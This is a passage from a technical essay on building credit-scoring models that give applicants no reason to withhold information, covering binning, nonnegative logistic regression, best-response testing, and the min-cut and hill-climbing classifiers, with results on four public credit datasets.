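Entropy is 1 for an even mix of labels and 0 if everyone has the same label. The method tries every possible cut, picks the one that lowers the average entropy most, and then repeats the search on each side.

The search needs a stopping rule, because enough cuts would eventually isolate every applicant. Fayyad and Irani took theirs from the minimum description length principle, which favours whichever model gives the shortest total description of the model and the data. A cut makes the labels cheaper to describe, but the description must now include the cut. Dougherty, Kohavi and Sahami (1995), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Discretization of Continuous Features*, give the full formula. For $N$ people, with both labels present on both sides, the method keeps a cut only if

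$$N\cdot\text{Gain}\ \ge\ \log_2(N-1)+\log_2 7-2\big[\text{Ent}(S)-\text{Ent}(S_1)-\text{Ent}(S_2)\big]$$

Here $S$ is the whole group, $S_1$ and $S_2$ are its two parts, and Gain is the fall in average entropy. The left side is the number of bits the cut saves on the labels. On the right, $\log_2(N-1)$ is the number of bits needed to state where the cut goes, and the remaining terms are the number needed to describe the labels on each side.

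For the 750 applicants who reported their credit use, the best first cut is at 30%. It saves 85 bits and requires 14, so the method keeps it. A second cut in the lower part, between 0% and 1%, saves 23 bits and requires 13, giving the three ranges. With a tenth as many applicants and the same repayment rates, even the first cut would save only 8.5 bits and require 10.6, so the method would not split the feature.

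Because the method considers one cut at a time, it can miss the shapes that make bins useful. Suppose the three groups repaid at rates of 60%, 90% and 60%. Either first cut would save 12.6 bits but use 14.2, so the search would stop before making any cuts, even though making both would save 58 bits. A lender that expects a middle range to be best should plot the repayment rates before accepting that a feature needs no cuts.

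Cross-validation avoids this problem if the candidates include several ranges from the start. The lender might divide the feature into two, three, five and ten ranges with equal numbers of people, fit the constrained model to each version and keep the one with the lowest log loss on held-out data. It has to choose the cut points again within each training portion, because choosing them once from all the data lets the held-out labels influence the model and biases the comparison towards too many ranges.

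How the lender chooses the bins may matter less than whether it uses them at all. Dougherty and colleagues tested several binning methods on 16 datasets with naive Bayes, a classifier that treats features as independent. Its average accuracy was 76.6% with the original numbers, 83.0% with ten ranges of equal width and 84.0% with the entropy method. Logistic regression may gain less, because their version of naive Bayes assumed that every numerical feature followed a bell curve, and binning removed the need for that assumption.

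### How credit scorecards treat missing values

Lenders have long used bins in credit scorecards. *Optimal binning* (Navas-Palencia, 2020) lists the usual requirements: missing values get their own bin, each bin holds at least 5% of the records, and every bin contains both good and bad outcomes. Navas-Palencia's software starts with many narrow ranges and merges neighbours to separate good and bad risks as well as possible. It can require default rates to move in one direction across the bins, or to rise and then fall. He notes that many programs add the "missing" bin only after choosing the others, so these limits don't apply to it.

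Analysts then usually check the bins by hand, one feature at a time, and replace each with its weight of evidence:

$$\text{WoE}_k=\ln\frac{\text{share of all good outcomes that fall in bin } k}{\text{share of all bad outcomes that fall in bin } k}$$

A logistic regression gives each feature one weight, which multiplies the value assigned to the feature's bin. The value of a "missing" bin, like that of any other bin, comes from the outcomes of the cases in it, so a missing feature can earn more points than a reported one, as in the MathWorks example.

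The same happens in both of Poretschkin's scorecards. Monthly income was missing from almost a fifth of the training records, and 5.5% of those borrowers defaulted, compared with 8.8% of borrowers who reported incomes up to 2,692. In the scorecard with automatically chosen bins, a missing income earns 3 points, while a reported income of up to about 7,650 earns at most 2. More than two-thirds of the people who reported an income would have scored higher by withholding it. The lowest earners would have gained 8 points. Because 20 points double the odds, this would have improved their apparent odds of repaying by about 32%.

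Some lenders may not be allowed to score blanks this way. According to *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages* (2022), a survey of scorecard software, regulation may require that withholding information not improve an applicant's score. Binned indicators with nonnegative weights meet that requirement.

For a single feature, the lender can work out the effect by hand. It starts with the group of people with blanks and adds the reported range with the lowest repayment rate, if that rate is below the group's own. It then recalculates the group's rate and repeats the process until every remaining range has a higher repayment rate than the group. When Poretschkin's reported incomes are split into six ranges of roughly equal size, this procedure pools the blanks with the three ranges that cover incomes up to 5,382, and the pooled default rate is 7.6%. The three higher ranges keep their own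 default rates of 6.4%, 5.4% and 4.4%. So the truthful version still rewards high incomes, but no longer distinguishes low incomes from each other or from blanks.

A lender can also keep weights of evidence and make them truthful. It pools the blanks with the worst ranges as above, calculates the weights of evidence and subtracts the pool's value from all of them. Blanks then have an input of 0 and reported values have inputs of 0 or more, so one nonnegative weight per feature is enough. In the credit-use example, the inputs become 0.93, 2.28 and 0, and the weight is 1. However, this method fixes the spacing between a feature's inputs without taking the other features in the model into account. *An Overview on the Landscape of R Packages* recommends weights of evidence mainly for small datasets and notes that separate indicators may predict better when there is enough data.

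The choice of method may also have legal consequences in the EU. Poretschkin argues that a scorecard with bins chosen by an algorithm is more clearly an AI system under the AI Act than one with bins chosen by hand, even if both end in a logistic regression. The Act lists credit scoring as high-risk, but the European Commission's guidelines leave it unclear whether fitting a regression to hand-made bins counts as AI.

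### Coding mistakes

Analysts often drop one category and measure the others against it, because a full set of indicators would be redundant with the intercept. Here the blanks already serve as the reference. If the second lender drops the 1–30% range, its best applicants have all zeros, just like people with blanks. The constrained fit then gives people with 0% use a 70% chance of repaying and everyone else 62%. The model is still truthful, but it approves everyone and ranks the best group below people who don't use their credit. Dropping the over-30% range would do no harm in this example, since its weight is zero anyway. It would do harm if people with blanks repaid less often than heavy users, because the model could no longer tell them apart. Keeping every range is safest. If the training data contains no blanks, a small penalty on the weights determines the score for a blank, as it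 does with inverted copies.

Giving blanks their own indicator is more dangerous, because this missing-value flag can reward blanks and still pass a check for negative weights. With this fourth indicator, the second lender's model reproduces all four repayment rates with an intercept of −0.41 and weights of 1.25, 2.60, 0 and 0.65. A heavy user who leaves the field blank raises her score from −0.41 to 0.24 and gets the loan. Accuracy falls from 69% when everyone reports to 64% when all the heavy users withhold.

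Ranges with few people make a model fit noise. If a range contains ten people and seven repay, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 90%. If all ten repay, the weight grows without limit unless the lender adds a penalty. The constraint doesn't prevent this, because it removes negative estimates but keeps positive ones. By a rough calculation, a ten-person range that is really no better than a blank would get an average weight of about 0.25. The usual 5% minimum range size helps, as does merging neighbouring ranges with similar weights. Rare categories have no neighbours, but the lender can combine them into an "other" category.

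A value that falls outside every range gets the same score as a blank. The guarantee still holds, unlike when a value exceeds the upper bound used for an inverted copy, but an honest applicant can be denied a loan as a result. If the ranges are "0%" and "1–30%", someone with credit use of 0.4% gets no points for it. The ranges should meet without gaps, and the last one should have no upper limit.

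Bins also make the estimated chance of repaying drop suddenly, from 90% at 30% credit use to 48% just above it. Nobody can exploit this if applicants can only withhold values. In practice, someone at 32% might pay off a small part of her balance just before she applies, and someone at 0% might buy a coffee on her card and add 1.35 to her score. Credit use is also a ratio, so an applicant can lower it by leaving out a card with a high balance, just as she could improve a savings-to-debt ratio by leaving out a debt. The lender therefore needs a complete list of cards or a figure from a credit bureau.

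Inputs that change gradually remove the jumps. The lender picks several reference values, such as 0%, 15% and 60%, and splits a total of 1 between the two on either side of the reported value. Credit use of 30% lies a third of the way from 15% to 60%, so the inputs for those points are two-thirds and one-third. With the weights from the example, 30% contributes 1.52 and 32% contributes 1.42. The inputs are never negative and are all zero for a blank, so withholding still can't help the applicant. A feature and its inverted copy are the simplest case, with only two reference values. An applicant can still gain by changing her credit use, but a small change no longer has a large effect.

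### Explaining a refusal

Inverted copies need fewer weights than binned indicators: with 20 features, the lender fits 40 weights if it uses copies and 100 if it splits each feature into five ranges. But the weights on a feature and its copy are hard to interpret separately. For example, a model might count late payments up to a maximum of two, with a weight of 0.2 on the count and 1.0 on its inverted copy. Three indicators, one each for zero, one, and two or more late payments, can express exactly the same model.

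| Late payments | From the feature | From the copy | Total, or weight of the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| One | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Two or more | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Not provided | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If this is the only feature and the intercept is −1.0, an applicant needs at least 1.0 from it to get the loan. Someone with two late payments gets 0.4. The lender could explain her rejection from the indicators like this:

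> You reported two or more late payments, which earned 0.4 points, and you needed 1.0. One late payment would have earned 1.2 points, none would have earned 2.0, and leaving the question blank would have earned 0.

An explanation taken directly from the copy's weights would be much less helpful:

> Your two late payments earned 0.2 points each. You could also earn 1.0 point for each late payment fewer than the maximum of two, but you had two, so you earned none. Your total was 0.4, and you needed 1.0.

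This is accurate, but she could easily conclude that her late payments helped her. The lender has to subtract one weight from the other before it can tell her that applicants start with 2.0 points and lose 0.8 for each late payment up to two. That explanation is as clear as the table, and shorter if a feature has many possible values. The table can also mislead, because readers may take 0 points to be neutral when it is the lowest possible result.

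The difference matters in US lending because Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. Saying only that her score was too low isn't enough. The official commentary allows the lender to pick the factors on which she fell furthest below the average of applicants who just passed. Suppose those applicants typically had one late payment. A program that compared each input separately would place her 0.2 points above them on late payments and 1.0 below them on the copy. Her real shortfall is 0.8, so the program should add the two contributions before it ranks the reasons. If she left the field blank, the stated reason should be the missing information, not a payment history that the lender never saw.

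In 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about an automated credit assessment in Austria that giving someone a complex formula doesn't satisfy their right to an explanation under data protection law. The court suggested that explaining how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough. The points table shows an applicant this directly, as long as the lender also tells her how many points she needed.

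## Testing the model against applicants who withhold

An ordinary test on held-out data doesn't show how well a model will perform once applicants know the formula. The invented lender's original model classifies 76% of applicants correctly in such a test and 60% after the lender publishes the formula. To see the drop in advance, a model builder can work out which features each held-out applicant would withhold and also test the model with those features missing.

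### Computing each best response

The test needs applicants with known outcomes who were not in the training data and who had no reason to withhold anything. For each applicant, the builder scores the full report, finds the highest score the applicant could get by leaving features out, and compares the decisions based on the two scores. Values that were already missing from the full report stay missing, because applicants can drop values but can't add them.

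For an additive score, finding the best report is easy. One feature's points don't depend on the others, so an applicant should drop exactly those features for which a blank earns more than her true value. If $g_i(v)$ is again the number of points for reporting $v$ and $g_i(*)$ the number for a blank, her highest score is

$$s^*(x)=\beta_0+\sum_i \max\{g_i(x_i),\,g_i(*)\}$$

Mandatory features keep their reported points. If a feature has several inputs, such as an inverted copy or a set of bins, $g_i$ is their combined contribution, since leaving the field blank changes all of them. In an ordinary regression with mean imputation, an applicant should withhold any feature with a positive weight if her value is below average, or with a negative weight if it is above average.

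This shortcut doesn't work for decision trees and neural networks, because the effect of dropping one feature can depend on which others are present. Someone with $k$ features has $2^k$ possible reports, which is 16 for four features, about 8 million for 23 and about 18 quintillion for 64. With all features in use, Krishnaswamy and colleagues could therefore run the test on only one ordinary classifier, logistic regression with imputation. A builder with a larger model can try dropping one or two features at a time, but this may miss gains that depend on dropping several together.

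In nonnegative logistic regression, every applicant's highest score must equal the score of her full report. Any difference means that there is an error in the code. Here is the test on the 1,000 loan applicants:

| Model | Accuracy with full reports | Accuracy with best responses | Applicants who can raise their score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76% | 60% | 400 |
| Nonnegative | 60% | 60% | 0 |
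| Nonnegative with an inverted copy | 72% | 72% | 0 |
| The same, but with blanks filled in before copying | 76% | 60% | 400 |

The last model would pass a check for negative weights, but it fails the best-response test.

The builder should compare scores person by person, because overall accuracy can hide a problem. On the Australian credit data with four features and nothing removed, ordinary regression was 86.1% accurate with full reports and 86.2% accurate with strategic ones. Accuracy is even less reliable when one label is much more common. On the full Polish data, where about 93% of companies have the positive label, withholding raised the ordinary model's accuracy from 92.9% to 93.1%, apparently because the model then accepted nearly every company. But it ranked companies much less well, and its AUC fell from 0.772 to 0.448.

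### The 2021 experiment

Krishnaswamy and colleagues ran their tests on four sets of credit data from the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public collection. The sets contain 690 Australian, 1,000 German, 5,910 Polish and 30,000 Taiwanese records. For their main results, they discarded records at random until both labels were equally common, which left 614, 600, 820 and 13,272 records.

They then deleted between 0% and 50% of all values at random to imitate natural gaps. They trained each model on half of the records, tested it on the other half, and repeated this 100 times. They used either all the features or the four most strongly related to the label. For ordinary logistic regression, they filled gaps in numeric features with the average and gaps in categorical features with the most common value.

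Their supplement gives these accuracies for all features with 20% of values removed:

| Model | Reports | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | full | 80.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 58.5% |
| Nonnegative with bins | full | 80.6% | 65.1% | 77.3% | 66.9% |
| Nonnegative with copies | full | 80.6% | 66.1% | 53.8% | 66.3% |
| Ordinary | full | 80.3% | 66.2% | 72.9% | 65.9% |
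| Ordinary | best response | 70.0% | 52.0% | 50.8% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary with bins | full | 81.1% | 65.7% | 78.2% | 69.8% |
| Ordinary with bins | best response | 72.2% | 54.9% | 50.3% | 50.0% |

The figures for the nonnegative models differ by up to 0.4 points from those in the main paper. The researchers assumed that applicants report all their features to these models, so the experiment doesn't test whether the models as coded remove the incentive to withhold. The supplement labels one version "w/ neg." without explaining the term, which presumably means that the version includes inverted copies of the features.

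The ordinary model drops by 10 to 22 percentage points when applicants withhold features, and on every dataset it ends up below all three nonnegative versions. This happens because an applicant who leaves every field blank gets the score of someone with average or typical values. If that score is high enough to pass, everyone can get accepted. If it is slightly too low, an applicant can still pass by reporting only her good values, and with dozens of features she is likely to have enough of them.

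The binned models best show how much performance is lost by ensuring truthfulness, because the ordinary and nonnegative versions use the same kind of ranges. When applicants withhold nothing, the nonnegative version is 0.5 points behind on the Australian data, 0.6 on the German, 0.9 on the Polish and 2.9 on the Taiwanese. The different treatment of blanks may account for part of these gaps. On the Taiwanese data, the gap grows from zero when no values are missing to 4.7 points when half are, as the theory predicts. Deterring withholding conflicts with treating blanks fairly only if some people really lack the data.

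### Results with four features

The case for the plain nonnegative model is weaker with four features. These are the supplement's accuracies, again with 20% of values removed:

| Model | Reports | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | full | 78.8% | 65.3% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Nonnegative with bins | full | 80.0% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 64.6% |
| Nonnegative with copies | full | 79.3% | 66.1% | 65.2% | 67.1% |
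| Ordinary | full | 79.7% | 66.3% | 71.4% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary | best response | 79.1% | 58.2% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Reduced-feature | full | 80.8% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Reduced-feature | best response | 54.5% | 50.8% | 51.1% | 59.0% |

Even when applicants withhold features, the ordinary model does better than the plain nonnegative model on three of the four datasets. On the Australian and Polish data, the imputed values mostly hurt applicants. With bins, the nonnegative model does better than the ordinary model on all four datasets.

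The ordinary model's results under withholding also vary widely between runs. On the German data, their standard deviation across the 100 runs is 8.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the plain nonnegative model. This is probably because an average applicant scores close to the threshold on balanced data, so small differences in the training half decide whether the model accepts someone with a blank form.

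Reduced-feature modelling, which uses separate models for different sets of missing features, fails badly unless the training data is complete. With complete training data, it had only one model and rejected every incomplete application, so withholding didn't help. Its accuracy on the Australian data was 86.1% whether applicants reported fully or strategically. With 10% of values removed, its accuracy was 82.7% with full reports and 54.3% with strategic ones. Krishnaswamy and colleagues explain that many of the separate models then have few training examples, which gives applicants several ways to get accepted.

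### Why the plain model learned nothing in Taiwan

With four features, the plain model classified 49.9% of the Taiwanese borrowers correctly, which is no better than accepting everyone. Its AUC was 0.500 with a standard deviation of zero across the runs. Random scores would give an AUC slightly above 0.5 in some runs and slightly below it in others, so an AUC of exactly 0.5 every time suggests that the model gave all borrowers the same score, as it would if every weight were zero. On the unbalanced data, its accuracy was 77.9%, the same as accepting everyone would give.

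Repayment delays probably explain this. The UCI Machine Learning Repository describes six features that record repayment status in different months, where −1 means paid on time, 1 means a delay of one month, and so on up to 9 for nine months or more. A higher number is a worse sign, so a nonnegative model has to ignore these features if it has no others. Krishnaswamy and colleagues don't name the four features they selected, saying only that all four are ordinal, meaning that their values have an order. Education might also be one of them, since Hugging Face's *Default of Credit Card Clients Dataset* lists it as 1 for graduate school, 2 for university and 3 for high school, but repayment delays are a more likely choice in a dataset about default.

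The other versions support this explanation. Copies raise accuracy to 67.1% and bins raise it to 64.6%, so the four features contain useful information that the plain model couldn't use. Anyone who applies the method to this data should add 1 to the repayment status before coding blanks as 0, so that no reported value is negative.

### Bins compared with copies

The remark by Krishnaswamy and colleagues that bins do better in practice than inverted copies is clearly true only of the Polish data. With all features, bins were ahead on that data by 22 to 25 points at every level of missing data. On the German data, copies were ahead at every level, but by at most 1.3 points. On the Australian data, copies did better when few values were missing and bins did better when many were. The pattern was reversed on the Taiwanese data.

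Across the four datasets and six levels of missing data, bins were more accurate in 13 cases and copies in 10, with one tie. With four features, bins were more accurate in 13 cases and copies in 11. Many of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so a lender should try both on its own data.

### Why copies failed on the Polish data

With nothing removed, copies can match any linear model, so they should do about as well as ordinary regression. They did on the Australian, German and Taiwanese data, where they came within 0.2 points of ordinary regression with four features and equalled or slightly beat it with all features. On the Polish data, they reached only 56.5% with all features, compared with 74.6% for ordinary regression. Truthfulness can't explain this gap, because a truthful model could have matched the ordinary one.

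Overfitting is also unlikely to explain the gap, which probably comes from a problem in training. Copies double the number of weights, but when every value is present they don't add any prediction rules that ordinary regression lacks. The gap also appears with just four features, where copies reached 66.0% and ordinary regression 73.8%.

The AUC depends only on how the model ranks applicants, not on the threshold. With all features and nothing removed, it was 0.691 with copies, 0.705 for the plain model and 0.801 for ordinary regression. If the scores of good and bad companies followed two bell curves of equal width, a model with an AUC of 0.691 could be about 64% accurate with the right threshold. The model with copies was only 56.5% accurate, so its intercept was probably wrong. With 20% of values removed, copies and the plain model again had nearly the same AUC (0.686 and 0.692), but their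 accuracies were 53.8% and 60.3%.

A better threshold wouldn't have been enough, since ordinary regression also ranked companies much better, so the weights must have been far from their best values. The errors in the printed algorithm's clipping and stopping rule could cause both problems. Extreme values may also have contributed by slowing training, because a copy measured from a very high maximum hardly varies among ordinary companies.

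A builder can detect this kind of failure without any test data. The plain model is the same as the model with copies when every copy has a weight of zero. Without penalties, adding copies therefore can't raise the training loss if training has finished. If no values are missing, the model with copies should also have the same training loss as ordinary regression. If either check fails, the builder should fix the training before blaming the constraint.

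### What the simulation leaves out

Krishnaswamy and colleagues deleted values at random, so the gaps in their data carry no information about the applicants. Real gaps often do, as with the invented lender's applicants who have no payment record. Random deletion also spreads the gaps evenly. With a fifth of values missing, about 41% of applicants have all four features, but fewer than one in a million would have all 64. A real lender is more likely to see many complete applications and a smaller group with the same few fields blank.

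The researchers simulated applicants who know the formula and always send the report that is best for them. Nobody in these datasets withheld anything in response to the models. Real applicants may know less, which can make a model that isn't truthful more or less accurate than in the simulation. In the loan example, the ordinary model is 60% accurate if all 400 late payers leave the field blank. Accuracy falls to 48% if only the 280 who won't repay leave it blank, and rises to 88% if only the 120 who will repay do. A builder who needs a range of accuracies for an ordinary model should simulate partial withholding too. A truthful model doesn't need this test as long as nobody withholds by mistake.

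Some recent work drops the assumption that applicants know the formula. In *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), applicants have only beliefs about which classifier is in use, and the decision-maker chooses how much to reveal about it. Revealing some of this information can help qualified applicants pass without telling unqualified ones enough to do the same. In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026), the decision-maker announces a set of possible classifiers and uses one of them. Both papers concern people who change their features, so neither measures how withholding would work under uncertainty.

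The simulation also keeps the pool of applicants fixed, but people who leave blanks might stop applying to a lender that starts to reject them for it. *Classification Under Strategic Self-Selection* (Horowitz, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) studies people who decide whether to apply based on the cost of applying and their chances of passing. It also relies on simulated behaviour with real data.

All the accuracy figures for nonnegative logistic regression come from one research group. The abstract of an earlier workshop version by Krishnaswamy and colleagues mentions only their other two methods, so that version doesn't provide a separate test. A search in October 2026 found no independent replication and no newer experiment with the method on credit data.

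### Retraining on data from applicants who withheld

The experiment also assumes that applicants in the training data withheld nothing. A lender that has already published an ordinary model may no longer have such data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues leave open how best to train a truthful model on reports that were best responses to an earlier model.

Retraining an ordinary model on such reports can make its decisions swing back and forth. Suppose the invented lender uses a missing-value flag and later learns whether each applicant would have repaid. Its first model approves blanks, so all the late payers leave the field blank. The new data contains 400 clean records, of which 90% would have repaid, and 600 blanks, of which 40% would have. The retrained model rejects blanks. But nobody in the new data has reported a late payment, so if training starts with all weights at zero, the weight on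 late payments stays at zero. Anyone who reports late payments now gets the same score as someone with a clean record.

| Training data | Clean record | Late payments | Blank | Late payers' best response | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reports | approve | reject | approve | leave it blank | 60% |
| Late payers leave it blank | approve | approve | reject | report | 56% |

Once late payers report again, the data returns to its original state, and so does the next model. The cycle is harder to notice if applicants react slowly, as they do in the theory of Shao and colleagues. If late payers keep leaving the field blank, the retrained model seems to be 72% accurate until some of them try reporting their late payments and get loans.

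A nonnegative model with an inverted copy avoids this cycle. Trained on the same 400 clean records and 600 blanks, it has the same intercept and weights as when it is trained on honest data. The weight on late payments is again zero, but here that gives late payers the same score as a blank, so the model rejects them and is 72% accurate. Withholding makes no difference because the truthful model already treats late payers and people without a record alike. If late payers were better risks than people without a record, the lender would lose out because it could no longer tell the two groups apart.

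The result also depends on applicants with clean records continuing to report them. If the old model coded blanks as 0 and had no flag for them, a blank got the same score as a clean record, so some of these applicants may not have bothered to fill in the field. If more than 150 of the 400 left it blank, most applicants with blanks would repay. The new model would then approve everyone, and its accuracy would be 60%.

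Data from applicants who withheld can spoil the best-response test as well. If the late payers in the held-out data have already left the field blank, the lender's original model gives all 1,000 applicants the same score and they have nothing left to withhold, so the model passes the test even though it isn't truthful. A builder who can't be sure the test data is honest should also test invented applicants who cover every value someone could report.

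The safest sources of training data are records from before the lender published its formula and records from a credit bureau. A truthful model can also restore the supply of complete records over time, since it removes the reason to withhold, and Krishnaswamy and colleagues list better data as one of its benefits. However, applicants gain nothing by reporting a value that scores the same as a blank, so the lender can add a small bonus for any reported value. With a bonus of 0.05, late payers would still be rejected, but they would score −0.355 if they reported their late payments and −0.405 if they left the field blank.

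The lender also has to know who repaid, and it learns this only for the loans it makes. Once the new model rejects everyone with late payments or a blank, the lender can't tell whether these groups have become better risks. Approving a small random sample of them would let it keep checking, but would lead to some extra defaults.

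## Choosing between this model and other truthful classifiers

Nonnegative logistic regression adds up evidence, which is a problem when one feature can substitute for another. Suppose a college puts SAT and ACT scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives them equal weights. An applicant who scores 0.5 on both tests totals 1.0, while one who submits only a 0.9 totals 0.9. Any threshold that admits the second applicant also admits the first, even if the college prefers one excellent score to two mediocre ones.

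The college can easily fix this case by replacing the two scores with the higher one, which is also a safe input. Binned indicators also work if only scores of at least 0.8 earn points.

Some other truthful rules cannot be expressed by any additive score. Suppose a lender wants to approve people who have a steady job and savings, or a guarantor and a home, but nobody with just one item from each pair. Job and savings must together reach the threshold, as must guarantor and home, so the four items must total at least twice the threshold. But job and guarantor must fall short of it, as must savings and home, so the same four items must total less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction. Adding the products "job × savings" and "guarantor × home" as inputs solves the problem, but the lender has to know which products to add, and twenty features have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

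### Every truthful classifier is a list of sub-rules

Krishnaswamy and colleagues show that every truthful classifier can be written as a list of sub-rules and accepts an applicant if any sub-rule does. Each sub-rule looks only at its own set of required features and rejects anyone who is missing one of them.

Such a list is always truthful. If a sub-rule accepts a shortened report, that report contains every feature the sub-rule requires. Those features have the same values in the full report, so the sub-rule accepts the full report too.

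Conversely, any truthful classifier $f$ can be turned into such a list. For each set of features $S$, let the sub-rule for $S$ accept an applicant if she has every feature in $S$ and $f$ would accept a report of $S$ alone. If $f$ accepts her full report, the sub-rule for her full set of features accepts her too. If $f$ rejects her full report, it also rejects every shortened version because it is truthful, so no sub-rule accepts her. The list may be long, since $k$ features have $2^k$ subsets.

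In the loan example, the best truthful rule needs only one sub-rule, which accepts applicants who provide a payment record with no late payments. A sub-rule can count late payments against an applicant without an inverted copy of that feature, because it rejects her if she hides them.

### The min-cut classifier

If a decision-maker knows how many qualified and unqualified people have each combination of features, an algorithm that Krishnaswamy and colleagues call MINCUT can find the truthful classifier with the fewest errors. The table shows its results on their college example, scaled up to 100 applicants for each combination of scores.

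| SAT | ACT | Qualified | Unqualified | Best decision on its own | Min-cut decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | 90 | 10 | admit | admit |
| high | low | 70 | 30 | admit | admit |
| low | high | 30 | 70 | reject | reject |
| low | low | 10 | 90 | reject | reject |
| high | none | 60 | 40 | admit | admit |
| none | high | 60 | 40 | admit | reject |
| low | none | 20 | 80 | reject | reject |
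| none | low | 20 | 80 | reject | reject |

The algorithm treats the problem as a network of pipes:

1. Draw a source, a sink and one node for each combination.
2. Run a pipe from the source to each node, with a capacity equal to the number of unqualified applicants. Cutting this pipe means admitting the group, and the capacity is the number of errors that causes.
3. Run a pipe from each node to the sink, with a capacity equal to the number of qualified applicants. Cutting this one means rejecting the group.
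4. Run a pipe of unlimited capacity from each combination to every shorter report it can be reduced to.
5. Find the set of pipes with the smallest total capacity that, once cut, stops all flow from source to sink.

Without the unlimited pipes, the college could choose the better decision for each group and make 200 errors. But it would then reject applicants with a low SAT and a high ACT while admitting those with only a high ACT, so water could still flow from the source to the first group, through the unlimited pipe to the second, and on to the sink. The college can stop this flow by admitting the first group, for a total of 240 errors, or by rejecting the second, for a total of 220. It rejects the second group and is right about 580 of 800 applicants, or 72.5%.

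A flow of 220 units is possible, so no cut can have a capacity below 220. The groups' own pipes carry 200 units. Another 20 can pass from "low SAT, high ACT", which has 40 units of spare capacity from the source, to "high ACT only", which has 20 units of spare capacity to the sink.

The infinite-capacity edges run from the fuller report to the shorter one in the paper's definition, but the other way in the supplement's proof, so anyone implementing the method should check their direction. Edges in the wrong direction would forbid the college from admitting a full report while rejecting a shortened one, even though that outcome is safe.

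Nonnegative logistic regression with an indicator for each score reaches the same decisions here. It gives everyone with a high ACT and no high SAT about a 45% chance of being qualified, so it rejects them. In the loan example, the minimum cut corresponds to 280 errors, or 72% accuracy, the same as the inverted copy.

The min-cut classifier has difficulty learning from a sample. It treats each combination of feature values as a separate case, so data about a score of 720 don't help it classify a score of 721. It accepts a new applicant only if she can match an accepted combination from the sample, dropping features if necessary. Krishnaswamy and colleagues give an example with two features that can take any value between 0 and 1. A new applicant with both features almost never matches anyone in the sample, so the classifier rejects her whatever her values are. Grouping values into a few ranges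 helps, but four features with five ranges each still have 1,296 combinations once blanks are included.

### Hill-climbing

The same researchers' other method, HILL-CLIMBING, learns a limited number of sub-rules. The decision-maker chooses the sets of required features and a type of classifier for the sub-rules, such as ordinary logistic regression. Training then improves one sub-rule at a time:

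1. Set aside everyone whom any of the other sub-rules accepts, since this sub-rule can't change their result.
2. Train the sub-rule to make as few errors as possible on the people who remain.
3. Move to the next sub-rule, and keep going round until the number of errors stops falling.

No step can increase the number of training errors if the sub-rule is the best one for the remaining people. Training continues only if each full round corrects at least one more case, so it must end. In the experiments, training usually took no more than five rounds.

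It may not end at the best classifier, though. Suppose the invented lender uses one sub-rule that requires no features and another that requires a payment record, and both start by rejecting everyone. If it trains the no-features sub-rule first, that sub-rule accepts everyone, because 60% would repay. Nobody is left for the other sub-rule to learn from, and accuracy stays at 60%. If it trains the payment-record sub-rule first, that sub-rule accepts the people with clean records. Only 240 of the remaining 600 people would repay, so the no-features sub-rule rejects them, and accuracy is 72%. A lender should try several orders and keep the best result.

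The printed algorithm also differs from the convergence proof, which updates one sub-rule while the others stay fixed. The pseudocode instead trains every sub-rule against the previous round's versions of the others. Suppose 80 people pass both of two tests, and 60 of them are qualified. Ten more pass only the first test and ten only the second, with three qualified in each group, and nobody else is qualified. There is one sub-rule per test, and in the first round each accepts anyone who passes its test. In the second round, each trains only on people the other rejected. Only three in ten of those who pass its test are qualified, so both sub-rules now reject everyone, and the errors go back up. Updating one sub-rule at a time prevents this.

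More sub-rules can express more, but they also make overfitting more likely. With $n$ sub-rules and $m$ training cases, the true error rate exceeds the training error rate, with probability at least $1-\delta$, by at most an amount proportional to

$$\sqrt{\frac{dn\,\log(dn)\,\log m+\log(1/\delta)}{m}}$$

Here $d$ is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible each sub-rule is and equals $k+1$ for a linear rule on $k$ features. Quadrupling the number of sub-rules slightly more than doubles this bound. The number of non-empty subsets grows from 15 with four features to 1,023 with ten, so with more features the lender has to choose which subsets get a sub-rule.

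### Accuracy on the credit data

These are the main paper's accuracies with four features and a fifth of the values missing, again with balanced labels and full reports.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | 78.8% | 65.4% | 63.9% | 49.9% |
| Hill-climbing | 79.2% | 63.9% | 65.9% | 64.8% |
| Min-cut | 77.0% | 58.0% | 50.1% | 65.2% |
| Nonnegative with bins | 80.0% | 65.1% | 69.8% | 64.6% |
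| Hill-climbing with bins | 79.4% | 64.1% | 69.2% | 65.0% |
| Min-cut with bins | 78.9% | 62.9% | 69.2% | 64.9% |

Krishnaswamy and colleagues conclude that hill-climbing is the most reliable method when there are few features. That is fair for the unbinned versions, where only hill-climbing never fails badly. But with bins, the nonnegative model is slightly ahead on three of the four datasets and 0.4 points behind on the other. Binning helps min-cut most on the Polish data, where all four features are continuous and the unbinned version does no better than guessing.

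Hill-climbing has to be adapted when all the features are available. One version picks the four most useful features in the training data. Another uses 60 sub-rules, 30 with one required feature and 30 with two.

| Method | Australia | Germany | Poland | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonnegative | 79.8% | 65.4% | 60.7% | 58.8% |
| Hill-climbing, four features | 79.5% | 62.5% | 67.8% | 64.8% |
| Hill-climbing, 60 sub-rules | 77.7% | 61.7% | 65.8% | 63.8% |
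| Min-cut | 49.6% | 49.9% | 49.9% | 49.9% |
| Nonnegative with bins | 80.5% | 65.3% | 77.3% | 66.7% |
| Hill-climbing with bins, four features | 79.4% | 63.2% | 69.4% | 64.9% |
| Hill-climbing with bins, 60 sub-rules | 78.2% | 62.0% | 72.4% | 64.4% |
| Min-cut with bins | 53.4% | 50.3% | 49.9% | 55.0% |

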